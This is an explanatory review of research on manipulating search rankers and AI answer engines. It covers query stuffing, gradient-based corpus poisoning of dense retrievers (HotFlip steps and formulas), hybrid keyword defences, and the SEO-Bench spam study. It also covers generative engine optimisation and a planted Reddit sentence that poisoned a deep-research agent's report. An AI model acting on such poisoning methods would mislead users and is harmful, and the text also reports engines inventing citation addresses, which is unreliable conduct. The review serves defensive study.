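The studies also measured failure differently and used different irrelevant passages. Tamber and Lin counted scores of 2 or 3 as failures, while Alaofi and colleagues averaged the size of every error, including a rise from 0 to 1. These differences matter most for sensible but irrelevant passages. Alaofi and colleagues chose ones that a search system had already returned for the query, so many were probably on a related subject. Adding the query to these passages usually raised GPT-4's score to 1, which Tamber and Lin would not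 have counted as a failure. Tamber and Lin chose their irrelevant passages at random, which makes them easier to reject.

A newer test found a smaller but persistent effect. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted the query into passages in eight languages, including English, Irish, Swahili and Vietnamese. They then counted how often two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, rated a passage as more relevant than human judges did.

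GPT-OSS-20B overrated 22% of the passages before the attack and between 25% and 31% after it, depending on the language. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 26% to between 30% and 38%. The paper also gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%, so the exact increase is uncertain.

This attack exploits neural models' ability to match text across languages. BM25 cannot match an English query with its Vietnamese translation, but a multilingual neural model can. A page owner could therefore repeat a query in a language that most of the page's readers do not know. Vo and colleagues found that a language model instructed to remove copies of the query caught nearly all of them but sometimes missed reworded queries.

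### Attacks on the vector space

Repeating the query requires no knowledge of the ranking model. An attacker with a copy of a dense retriever can also calculate which words will move a text's vector towards a query's. The calculation uses the gradient, which measures how much the similarity between the two vectors would change if the vector of one word in the text changed slightly.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated and extended earlier work on a method called HotFlip. It starts with a passage of 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words. It picks one token at random and estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the passage's similarity to the query:

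$$\Delta s\approx(e_{t'}-e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}s(q,a)$$

Here $s(q,a)$ is the similarity between the query $q$ and the planted passage $a$, $e_t$ is the vector of the current token, and $e_{t'}$ is the vector of its replacement. One gradient is enough to compare every token in the vocabulary. Because the estimate is rough, the program tries the 100 most promising tokens and keeps the best one if it raises the similarity. It repeats this up to 5,000 times. The result is usually gibberish, but the retriever places it close to the query.

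One passage can also target many queries. The attacker sorts a set of known queries into groups and creates a passage for each group that has the highest possible average similarity to its queries. Li and colleagues made this much faster. When the retriever measures similarity by multiplying vectors together (the dot product), the average similarity to $n$ queries equals the similarity to their average vector:

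$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\cdot a=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\right)\cdot a$$

The program can therefore use one vector instead of calculating a gradient for each query. This change and processing the queries in batches cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

BM25 has no equivalent weakness because it doesn't use trained vectors, and a passage with none of the query's words scores zero. To match thousands of different queries, a page would need words from all of them, and the length discount would then lower its score for each.

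Some dense retrievers were much easier to manipulate than others. In a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, a single planted passage reached Contriever's top 20 results for about 80% of questions that the attacker had not seen, and planting fifty raised this to 99%. With a version of DPR trained on the same questions, a single passage never reached the top 20, and planting fifty worked for only 7% to 12% of questions.

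Li and colleagues partly explain the difference by the length of the vectors. A dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by their lengths, so a long passage vector can score well even if its direction matches the query poorly. In a related test, the vectors of passages planted for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. A planted vector of that length with a cosine of only 0.2 scores about 1.70 times the query vector's length, slightly more than a normal vector of average length that points in exactly the same direction as the query. For Dragon+, a more resistant retriever, the planted vectors were only 8% longer than normal. Scoring by cosine alone removes the advantage of longer vectors.

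### Retrievers built from large language models

Newer dense retrievers are often built from large language models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked six of these and two older models with the faster version of HotFlip (*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, 2026). The table shows how often at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
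|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older type) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older type) | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models were generally harder to attack, but DIVER did worse than BGE-M3 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. Size helped in the Qwen3 family, where attacks on HotpotQA succeeded 25.1% of the time against the smallest model and 11.0% against the largest.

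GTE's training is not public, so nobody outside the company that made it knows why it resisted every attack. Li and colleagues noticed that GTE processes each word using the words both before and after it, while most models of this kind use only the words before. They gave a small Qwen3 model the same ability and retrained it, but it became no more stable. They also spread its vectors more evenly through the space, since models with tightly bunched vectors had seemed more fragile, but this did not improve its handling of reworded queries either.

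An attacker also has to make passages for the specific model that will search them. When Li and colleagues planted passages made for one retriever in a collection searched by another, fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded for any pair of models. Google and Bing do not publish their ranking models, so this method is a greater danger to organisations that search their documents with a public model. An attacker could try to train an imitation of a secret model from its search results, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

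Gibberish is also of little use to most spammers, who need visitors to read the page and buy something. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that produces more natural text without knowing any queries. It alters the vectors of the words in a well-ranked document while keeping them close to the original, and a second model turns the altered vectors back into different words. This takes less than two minutes per document, and the results work on other retrievers more often than HotFlip's. But the method is still designed to put useless text at the top of the results, so it suits someone who wants to damage a search engine better than someone who wants to sell a product.

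### Adding keywords to vector search

A search engine can make the attack harder by combining dense retrieval with BM25, because a text made only to exploit the vector space need not contain the query's words. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack planted two documents, one mostly harmless and one with dangerous advice, and altered at most 15% of their tokens, so they remained fairly readable. With vector search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks. With BM25 added, no attack got both into the top five, whether BM25 supplied 30%, 50% or 70% of the score.

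The protection weakened when the attack also targeted BM25. When Thornton chose words that raised both the vector similarity and the keyword match, between 20% and 44% of attacks succeeded, in 25 trials on a smaller collection. The attack by Sung and colleagues did even better, cutting their hybrid retriever's SciFact score by 61%, from 0.465 to 0.183. Their planted documents contained the query itself, which strongly raised the documents' relevance scores in both parts of the hybrid. Combining the methods therefore blocks a text that exploits only one of them but does little against plain keyword stuffing.

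Thornton's results also depend on the attacker's aim. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, all 25 attacks reached the top five with or without BM25. Thornton counts them as failures because the planted documents also appeared for most harmless queries, where someone might notice them. But a spammer who earns money from every visitor would welcome the extra exposure.

### Language models that rank a whole list

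A language model can also read several candidates together and rank them, as a shopping assistant might. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of changing an item's description to move it up such a list. It tested them on 729 target items, mostly products, using four language models as rankers, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 8B. The study changed only the target's description, and it shuffled each list ten times because these models tend to favour items in certain positions.

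The main measure is the number of places gained divided by the largest possible gain. In a list of ten, a score of 1 means a move from last place to first, and each place is worth about 0.11. Three gradient-based methods scored 0.013 to 0.031, a gain of less than a third of a place. Six ways of having a language model rewrite the whole description scored 0.079 to 0.125, a gain of roughly one place. The most successful method repeatedly tested new wording on the ranker and refined the versions that ranked best.

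The gradient-based methods had full access to one ranker's internal weights, while the rewriting model had no access to the ranker. But the attackers did not know what prompt the ranker would be given, and the tokens they chose often stopped working under a different prompt. Persuasive writing was less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Secrecy therefore gives limited protection here too, since owners can get further with good copywriting or by testing their changes on the public product.

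The size of these gains depends heavily on how researchers calculate them. One gradient-based method scored 0.026 with the five datasets weighted equally and 0.097 with every item weighted equally, because it worked mainly on the largest dataset. Nimase and colleagues also found that changing only the evaluation script could alter a measured gain fivefold. Readers therefore cannot tell from percentages in separate studies whether a dense retriever, a reranker or a language model is safest.

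Nimase and colleagues measured these gains using an earlier generation of rankers, four language models from 2024 that are small by current standards.

### Do neural rankers prefer machine-written text?

If a ranker preferred machine-written text, a site could rank higher by having a language model reword its pages, without adding anything useful or using any obvious trick. Researchers test for this preference by having a language model rewrite human passages, keeping the meaning the same, and putting both versions in one collection. An unbiased ranker should rank them about equally.

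*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 collections. It measured the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, giving more weight to higher positions. A score of −0.10 means that 45% of the weighted results were human-written and 55% machine-written.

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on examples of queries and relevant passages. They favoured the machine-written versions in all 70 combinations of model and collection, and 61 of these differences were statistically significant. Most of the differences were modest, but in the largest (−0.34), machine-written passages made up 67% of the weighted top five.

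The other retrievers did not share a preference, so favouring machine-written text is not inherent in neural retrieval. Among five general-purpose models, GTE favoured machine-written text in 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human-written text in 12. SimCSE, which was trained without relevance labels, favoured human-written text in 13.

Training can create a preference for machine-written text. Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had learned without labels and trained them on relevance examples from MS MARCO. On that collection, SimCSE's value moved from +0.384, a strong preference for human text, to −0.053, a slight preference for machine-written text. The other two retrievers also moved towards machine-written text.

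The researchers trace this to the training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant were on average more fluent than the rest of the collection and used slightly more specific words. Language-model rewrites differed from the human originals in the same ways, so a retriever that learns to associate fluency with relevance will favour machine-written text too. Fluency and word specificity explain very little by themselves, since their correlations with the retrievers' scores were between 0.003 and 0.033 in magnitude. The vectors provide stronger evidence, because the average shift from human to machine-written text pointed in a similar direction to the shift from irrelevant to relevant text. Choosing more balanced training examples reduced the preference, as did removing that direction from the vectors.

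Keyword ranking can also favour machine-written text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three other keyword methods. These favoured human-written passages when people had written the queries, and machine-written passages when a language model had reworded the queries. Keyword methods rank a passage higher when its wording is similar to the query's. AI answer engines often write their own search queries, so even BM25 might favour machine-written pages when one of these engines uses it.

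Machine-written text also helped the attacks by Tamber and Lin. When GPT-4o wrote a relevant passage of about 200 words and the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence, dense retrievers ranked the altered passage first 19% to 41% of the time. The same attack on existing passages succeeded 2.5% to 9.9% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of machine writing, because only the altered copies of existing passages had to outrank their own originals.

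In live search, any such advantage may be too small to notice. Researchers He and Govindan found that Bing ranked mostly machine-written sites slightly lower than others. Those sites may have had fewer links or worse content, differences that the laboratory tests exclude by keeping the meaning the same and ignoring everything outside the text. A search engine combines its ranking models with links, clicks and spam filters, so it can demote a page that one of its models would have put first, or promote one that the model would have ranked low.

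## Do AI answer engines filter out traditional web spam?

AI answer engines cite very few of the spam pages that get into Google's results, according to the main test so far. Most of this resistance seems to come from the search index and from how the engines reword queries, not from a language model detecting spam. The test also overstates the engines' resistance, because it followed only pages that had already reached Google's results.

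### A thousand pages that had fooled Google

In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested complete products instead of single ranking models. They began with 11,800 search terms. Of these, 2,499 came from earlier research and related to illegal or prohibited content, and 9,301 were popular searches from Google Trends. They saved Google's top 50 results for each term and ran programs on them to detect five kinds of spam.

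This produced 1,602 pairs, each consisting of a query and a spam page. SEO-Bench contains 1,000 of these pairs, 200 for each of five techniques: cloaking, keyword stuffing, link farms, redirection from vulnerable reputable sites, and "semantic confusion", which mixes an illicit advertisement into text copied from legitimate pages.

Chen and colleagues put each query to nine engines three times, for a total of 27,000 requests. Four of the engines are commercial products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo) and five are open-source programs (Open WebUI, Khoj, Storm, Perplexica and GPT Researcher). The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the engine's final references did not include the spam page, and the engines blocked 99.78% of attacks. They also divided the process into three phases and calculated a blocking rate for each phase, counting only the attacks that reached it.

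| Phase | What counts as blocking | Blocking rate | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the query | The engine does not search the web | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | The engine searches, but the spam page is not in the results | 98.2% | 15 |
| Summarising | The spam page is in the results but not in the answer's references | 85.2% | 2 |

The overall figure follows from the three rates:

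$$1-(1-0.157)(1-0.982)(1-0.852)\approx 0.9978$$

### Queries that never reached the web

ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, which accounts for more than half of the nine-engine average of 15.7%. It refused 30.6% of these queries for safety reasons (about 23% of all queries) and treated the keywords in the other 69.4% (about 53% of all queries) as a statement instead of something to look up. Gemini ran no search for 16.3% of the queries, and about two thirds of those cases were refusals.

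Refusals were common because 600 of the 1,000 queries were terms for illicit content. A refusal keeps the user away from spam, but it is based on the request and not on any page, so it would not help someone looking for an air purifier.

ChatGPT did not search for about 62% of the popular, harmless queries in the keyword-stuffing and link-farm groups, which kept both spam and fresh information out of its answers. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found both a benefit and a drawback to skipping a search. GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching once. But when asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it wrongly reported that he was alive.

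### Rewritten queries

Eight of the ten products that Chen and colleagues surveyed turn the user's words into one or more new queries before searching. GPT Researcher lengthened 78% of the queries in the test, while most of the other engines whose rewritten queries were visible tended to shorten them. Developers added this step to improve the results, but it also makes spamming harder, because the engine may not search for the phrase that people type and that a spammer has fitted a page to.

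The researchers measured the effect by running the rewritten queries on Google. The original spam page was missing from the results 98.16% of the time. The researchers also grouped the queries by edit distance, roughly the share of characters that the rewriting changed.

| Share of the query changed | Spam page still in Google's results |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 9.5% |
| 10% to 20% | 9.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 1.6% |
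| More than 50% | 0.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that even small edits to a query defeat most spam. If the edits were the main cause, changing 15% of a query should defeat more spam than changing 5%, but the first two rows are almost identical. Many of the pages may instead have already dropped out of Google's results for the original query.

Ordinary search results usually change little when a query is slightly edited. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) replaced "what is" with "what's", for example, or "United States" with "U.S.". They scored the similarity of the results from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top positions. Google's lists scored 0.74 for the original and edited queries, compared with 0.86 for the same query run twice. Spam pages may be more sensitive to edits because their owners target exact phrases, but a drop to below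 10% is far larger than the change in ordinary results.

Chen and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which was to rerun the original queries unchanged on Google at the same time as the other tests. This matters because Google's results change quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches after about two months, 45% of all the pages found appeared in both runs. If both lists were equally long, about 38% of the original pages were missing from the second. Spam probably disappears faster, since most of the spam sites that Bevendorff and colleagues tracked were short-lived. Chen and colleagues also reported all 1,602 sites to Google, on a date they do not give. If Google acted before the test ended, that would have removed still more pages.

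The published figures are consistent with either time or query rewriting causing most of the loss of spam pages. If the unchanged queries would have found 10% of the pages, time would explain a loss of 90%, and rewriting would have cut the remaining 10% to about 1.8%, a reduction of roughly four fifths. If they would have found 80%, rewriting would explain most of the loss. The flat start of the table favours the first explanation.

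Rewriting also changed the query's meaning almost completely in 44 cases. An engine that searches for the wrong thing will miss good pages as well as spam.

The protection is weaker against pages that target a query's meaning instead of its wording. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a laboratory attack that planted documents designed to match the meaning of a question. Rephrasing the question stopped only 32.3% of the attacks that had succeeded.

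### A preference for established sites

Chen and colleagues also found that most of the engines favoured popular websites, which makes it harder for a new spam site to appear in their answers. The share of links to highly ranked sites was nearly 50% larger in ChatGPT's references than in Google's results. The open-source engines often fetch pages through search services such as Tavily, which Chen and colleagues credit with supplying better sources.

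Khoj and Perplexica were exceptions. More than 60% of their links were unreliable because the engines had invented the addresses. An engine that invents addresses does well on this test because its links don't lead to the spam page.

Other studies find that ChatGPT tends to cite popular sites, but most of its competitors do not. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries on six AI engines, Google and Bing. They looked up each cited site's rank among the web's most visited sites, where 1 is the most visited. The median rank was 713 for ChatGPT and 746 for Google. For the other five AI engines, it ranged from 1,362 for Perplexity to 3,912 for Microsoft's Copilot.

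Grossman and colleagues also found that Google's ordinary search relied more on popular sites than AI Overviews or Gemini did. Its first result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. A preference for established sites may help explain ChatGPT's results, but it cannot explain why AI engines in general resist spam.

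Such a preference also affects honest newcomers. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that AI engines mention and cite the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The pattern was much the same whether or not the engine searched the web, so the preference probably comes partly from the model's training. Spammers, such as the operators studied in *GEOHunter* (2026), can also get round the preference by publishing on platforms the engines already favour.

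### Pages left out of the answer

A spam page that survives retrieval often has little to do with the query, so a language model is unlikely to use it in its answer. Chen and colleagues think the summarising phase removed so many spam pages for this reason and because the models were trained to avoid harmful material.

A classifier also counted links to illicit sites of any kind. Across the seven engines that show both the pages they retrieved and the pages they cited, the illicit share was on average 75% lower among the cited pages. Open WebUI's share fell from 11.0% to 0.2%, while Komo's fell only from 4.4% to 1.5%.

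The 85.2% blocking rate for summarising is based on few cases, since only about 15 attacks in 1,000 reached that phase. Perplexity's percentages correspond to 17 spam pages retrieved and six cited. Four of those six used semantic confusion, which Chen and colleagues consider the most dangerous technique. But when they checked by hand 100 pages their detector had flagged for it, only 77 used it, so one of the four that Perplexity cited may have been an ordinary page. If the error rates for all five detectors hold across the benchmark, about 110 of its 1,000 pages were wrongly included.

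ChatGPT cited none of the 1,000 benchmark pages, but the classifier marked 2% of ChatGPT's cited links as illicit. An engine can avoid the pages researchers are watching and still cite similar ones.

The benchmark's five categories also leave out the spam that shoppers are most likely to see, such as review farms, thin affiliate pages and mass-produced articles. These pages stay on the subject of the query, so filtering out irrelevant text would not remove them.

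### The effect of choosing Google's failures

SEO-Bench includes only pairs in which Google had let the spam page through, so Google's blocking rate on the benchmark is 0% by design, and almost any other engine would do better. Suppose two engines each let through 1% of spam pages, but their mistakes are unrelated. If researchers collect the pages that got past either engine, the other will block 99% of them, although both filter spam equally well.

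Real search engines do return very different results. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Grossman and colleagues scored the similarity between Google's and Bing's ordinary results at only 0.14. Google's results were slightly closer to those of AI Overviews (0.23) and Gemini (0.21). Bing would probably have blocked most of the benchmark too, without using a language model to write answers.

The test also makes it easier for an attack to succeed on Google than on the AI engines. A spam page in 45th place on Google counted as a success, although few searchers would see it. On an AI engine, the page had to be among a handful of references. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1. An engine that cites two pages would leave out at least 48 of Google's top 50, or 96%, even if it chose at random and all 50 were excellent.

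Measurements of ordinary pages support the same conclusion. Kirsten and colleagues found that AI Overviews typically had about nine links, fewer than 60% of which were in Google's top 100. A typical overview therefore included at most five or six of Google's top 100 pages and left out about 95% of them, whether they were spam or not. AI Overviews was not among the nine engines in the spam test, but Gemini overlapped with Google even less.

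The engines may still treat spam differently from other pages. Only 0.22% of the attacks succeeded, well below the rate at which ordinary top-50 pages seem to appear. But spam pages may also rank lower within the top 50 than good ones, which could help explain the gap. The researchers did not track legitimate pages from the same positions in the same Google results, which they would have needed to do to separate filtering from chance.

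### Tests that did not start from Google's failures

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, which date from 2024, and the experiment does not appear to have been replicated with 2026 models. But other studies have compared AI and traditional search without choosing pages that had fooled one of them.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same ordinary queries on every engine and counted a cited site as malicious if at least two security companies had flagged it. Such sites made up 0.23% to 0.34% of those cited by the six AI engines, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing, so the AI engines were no cleaner than Google. When several engines cited malicious sites for the same query, the sites were often the same, which suggests that the engines share weaknesses. These figures cover dangerous sites, such as those that spread malware. Most web spam is not dangerous in this way,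 so the study does not directly contradict the result for SEO-Bench.

An earlier test gave much worse results. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, took 100 malicious sites, had a language model pick five keywords from each, and entered these into seven AI engines. Of the responses, 47% contained a risky link, and 34% cited one in the answer itself.

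Chen and colleagues counted a failure only if the engine cited one particular page, while Luo and colleagues counted any risky page. Luo and colleagues also built their queries from the malicious sites' own text, which made those sites unusually good matches. Natural questions were mostly safer than keywords. With questions, 60 of ChatGPT's 100 responses contained no risky links, compared with 39 with keywords. For the Chinese engine Kimi, the number fell from 54 with keywords to 40 with questions.

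Newer models may choose better sources. *SourceBench* (2026) scored 3,996 web sources from 12 systems, including Google's ordinary search. GPT-5 came first, mainly because it was better at vetting sources for accuracy and accountability. However, a high average source quality does not show how well a system handles deliberate attempts to deceive it.

### The language model's share of the work

Of every 1,000 attacks in the main experiment, about 157 failed because the engine did not search, 828 failed at retrieval, and 13 failed at summarising. These counts slightly understate the effect of summarising, which only receives the pages that the earlier phases missed. If one phase had been removed and the other two had kept the same rates, the engines would have blocked 98.5% of attacks without summarising, 99.7% without the decision not to search, and 87.5% without retrieval.

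Retrieval was therefore the most important phase, and it did not need an AI ranker to block most of the spam. When Chen and colleagues gave Google the rewritten queries, it left out 98.16% of the spam pages, almost the same as the 98.2% that the AI engines blocked at retrieval. A language model contributed to Google's result by rewriting the queries, but it did not examine any pages. The passage of time may also explain part of the result.

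The model's own filtering of pages matters more when spam is common in the results, and it varies widely between products. Luo and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited only 13% of the risky links it had retrieved, while Perplexity cited 71%. The companies evidently built very different filters, so the use of a language model is weak evidence of how safe an engine is.

### Test sites made for AI engines

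Spammers will not keep using pages made for Google if AI engines ignore them. Chen and colleagues therefore built 450 blog sites, each advertising an invented brand of the same type of product. Fifty sites were plain, 50 used semantic confusion, and 50 used each of seven techniques aimed at AI engines. The most successful techniques were "rewritten-query stuffing", which adds the queries an engine is likely to generate, and "segmented text", which halves paragraph length.

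The researchers asked each engine ten times to recommend a product, and told it to use only results from the researchers' own domain. This kept the test sites out of other people's searches. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 refused to open the sites, and Open WebUI cited none in its final answers. The table shows each group's share of the test sites cited by the remaining engines. The last column gives the smallest number of appearances that would produce the published percentages.

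| Engine | Plain sites | Rewritten-query stuffing | Segmented text | Appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 8 |
| Komo | 2.4% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 41 |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 24.3% | 59.5% | 37 |
| Perplexica | 19.4% | 0% | 51.6% | 31 |
| Khoj | 15.3% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 85 |
| Storm | 14.0% | 16.3% | 8.1% | 221 |

Each percentage is a group's share of the appearances for one engine, not a success rate. The shares of the nine groups add up to 100%, so a technique with no effect would get about 11%. Perplexity's 37.5% for segmented text could be as few as three appearances out of eight.

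Chen and colleagues conclude that the two techniques "double the manipulation rate". Every group had 50 sites, so the ratio of two groups' shares on a given engine shows how much more often one kind of site appeared there. The effect varies greatly between engines. Segmented text did better than plain text on five of the six engines and worse on Storm, while rewritten-query stuffing never worked on Perplexica. When the smallest possible counts for all six engines are added up, sites with segmented text appeared about 1.9 times as often as plain ones, and stuffed sites about 1.4 times as often.

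Even if the doubling were real, it would apply only to competition among the test sites, because the engines were instructed to ignore the rest of the web. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* repeats the finding as though the techniques doubled the rate at which manipulated content reaches answers, which the experiment did not measure. A site that beats 449 others on the same domain may still lose to every established shop and magazine in a normal search.

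Independent evidence also counts against large gains from rewording. *C-SEO Bench* tested such methods on question answering and product recommendations, in three subject areas each. Most were largely ineffective, and they often lowered a page's position. Moving a page higher in the list of texts the model receives, as traditional SEO tries to do, worked much better.

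## How can an AI-written answer be manipulated?

*C-SEO Bench* found that rewording a page did little to move it up in AI answers. Page owners can have more effect by writing text aimed at the language model instead of the reader, or by adding a sentence to someone else's page that AI engines already use.

Both methods can also affect rival pages because, as Hu pointed out, the model processes all the retrieved pages together. For instance, an attacker might plant a sentence describing a competitor as unreliable.

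The reader also gets one answer instead of a list. Someone looking at ten links can see who published each one and skip any that look suspicious. In an answer, a planted claim appears in the same tone as the accurate sentences around it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added one sentence praising Sol Azteca, a restaurant they had invented, to a Reddit search result about Mexican food near Austin. An AI system then wrote a report that called Sol Azteca "highly recommended", a few lines after several real restaurants.

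### How much the retrieved pages matter

A model can also answer from what it learned in training, which limits how much any web page can change the answer. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o use excerpts from web pages to rank well-known things, such as family SUVs, and niche ones, such as family lawyers in Toronto. Shuffling the excerpts moved entries in the well-known lists by an average of 2.3 places and those in the niche lists by 4.15. Swapping two names throughout the excerpts instead moved them by an average of 2.6 and 4.63 places, respectively.

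Even the lists on well-known subjects, which the researchers regard as stable, were far from fixed when compared with random ordering. Putting a list of ten in random order moves each entry only 3.3 places on average. Training clearly played a part, however, since 16% of the entries in these lists appeared in none of the excerpts.

When the researchers also told the model to use only the excerpts, shuffling them moved the niche entries by just 0.46 places. The instruction makes the order of the excerpts matter less, but it also makes the answer depend more on their content, including anything a seller has planted. Manipulation should therefore work best on subjects the model knows little about, such as a local lawyer or a new supplement.

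### The origin of generative engine optimisation

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) named generative engine optimisation (GEO) and built the first benchmark for it. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways, such as adding quotations or statistics, and compared the new answers with the old.

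Their main measure is the share of the answer that the model attributes to a page, with earlier sentences counting for more. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, calculate a page's score as

$$\text{PAWC}(j)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_{ij}}{C_i}\,|s_i|\,e^{-i/(N-1)}$$

PAWC stands for position-adjusted word count. The answer has $N$ sentences, and $|s_i|$ is the number of words in sentence $i$, excluding very short words. Sentence $i$ contains $C_i$ citations, of which $c_{ij}$ are to page $j$. A word in the last sentence counts about 37% as much as one in the first. Researchers usually convert the scores into shares that add up to 100 across the five pages.

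Adding quotations raised a page's average share from 19.3 to 27.2, an increase of 41%. Statistics raised it to 25.2 and references to 24.6, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7. Marketers often repeat the result as a promise that GEO brings "up to 40%" more visibility. Martinez points out that the model had already received all five pages, so the result does not mean 40% more visitors or a 40% better chance of being found.

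The gain also came entirely from the other pages, whose combined share fell by 7.9 points. The method was most useful to pages that Google had ranked lower. Adding references more than doubled the share held by pages in fifth place but cut the share held by pages in first place by 30%.

### Do the gains hold?

Sourirajan and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 queries from the same collection, using two newer models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding quotations raised a page's share by only 10% and 12%, respectively, while adding statistics raised it by 15% and 11%.

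The newer models may be harder to sway, but the rewriting instructions also changed. The new instructions forbade inventing quotations, sources or figures. The original study did not strongly require additions to be true, so some of its 41% may have come from fabricated material.

The instructions may not have solved this problem. After the model added quotations, an automatic score for the answer's faithfulness to the original page fell from 8.29 to 5.08. Sourirajan and colleagues note that the score drops with any departure from the original, so even true and useful additions lower it. But a model that doesn't look anything up has few ways to add a true quotation.

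*C-SEO Bench* reports weaker results, partly because it measures how early the answer cites a page instead of how many words the answer gives it. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendations, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest average gain was 0.36 of a place, whereas putting the page first in the model's input raised it by up to 2.77 places. Adding statistics to pages about debates moved them down 0.80 places.

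The two sets of results are compatible, because a page full of quotations may give the model more to write about without being cited any sooner. Martinez concludes from the wider literature that the most dependable advantages are relevance to the question and a high position among the retrieved texts. In one experiment he describes (Wan et al., 2024), models strongly favoured pages that addressed the question directly, often over pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references. This helps manipulators, because making a page match a question is much easier than answering the question correctly.

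Rewriting can also make a page harder to retrieve. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that runs the whole process from search to answer on 171,003 documents. When only their main text was rewritten, pages appeared about 9% less often in the first 20 results and 16% less often in the top ten after reranking, and they were cited 6% less often. A rewrite that made a page 10% more likely to be cited once the model had it, but 16% less likely to reach the model, would reduce its citations by about 8% overall.

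Nimase and colleagues found a similar conflict. Adding quotations moved products up when any of four language models ranked a whole list, but moved them down when a cross-encoder scored each product separately. A page owner who writes for the final model may therefore lose the page's place on the shortlist.

The evidence that rewriting pages brings more visitors is weak. Martinez reports a study of one website whose owner had rewritten some of its pages. Total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. A controlled analysis estimated that the rewriting itself multiplied visits by 1.82, but a check using a false starting date could not rule out chance.

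### When every competitor rewrites

A page that gains at the expense of other pages cannot keep its advantage once their owners use the same methods. When *C-SEO Bench* applied its two best methods to a growing share of the competing products, the average gain shrank steadily and approached zero once the share reached 100%.

Sourirajan and colleagues rewrote up to all four of a page's rivals, using a mixture of methods. With gpt-oss-120b, an unchanged page's share averaged 18.0 across these conditions, compared with 20.0 when no page was rewritten. When all four rivals were rewritten, even pages improved by one of the standard methods got less than 20.0. Owners who rewrite their pages may therefore end up worse off than if nobody had, though they still usually do better than owners who refuse.

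The researchers then trained a small model to read all five competing pages and choose the best combination of 15 rewriting styles for one of them. This raised the page's share to 32.6, which is 63% above the untouched average of 20, and the share fell by only 11.4% as competition rose to its highest level. But none of the simulated rivals used the same system. If all five owners used it, their average share would be 20 again, because the shares must add up to 100. The faithfulness score, which fell from 8.29 to 4.90 when one page used the system, might fall further if all five did.

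### Text aimed at the model

Quotations and statistics can be useful to readers, while other text serves only to influence the model. Martinez suggests telling them apart by asking whether the rewriting preserves the facts, whether the evidence is real, whether the text informs people instead of giving the model hidden instructions, and whether the author discloses a commercial interest. The first three questions are about the text itself, so they are easier to apply than the test in Google's spam policies, which is whether a page exists "primarily" to manipulate rankings.

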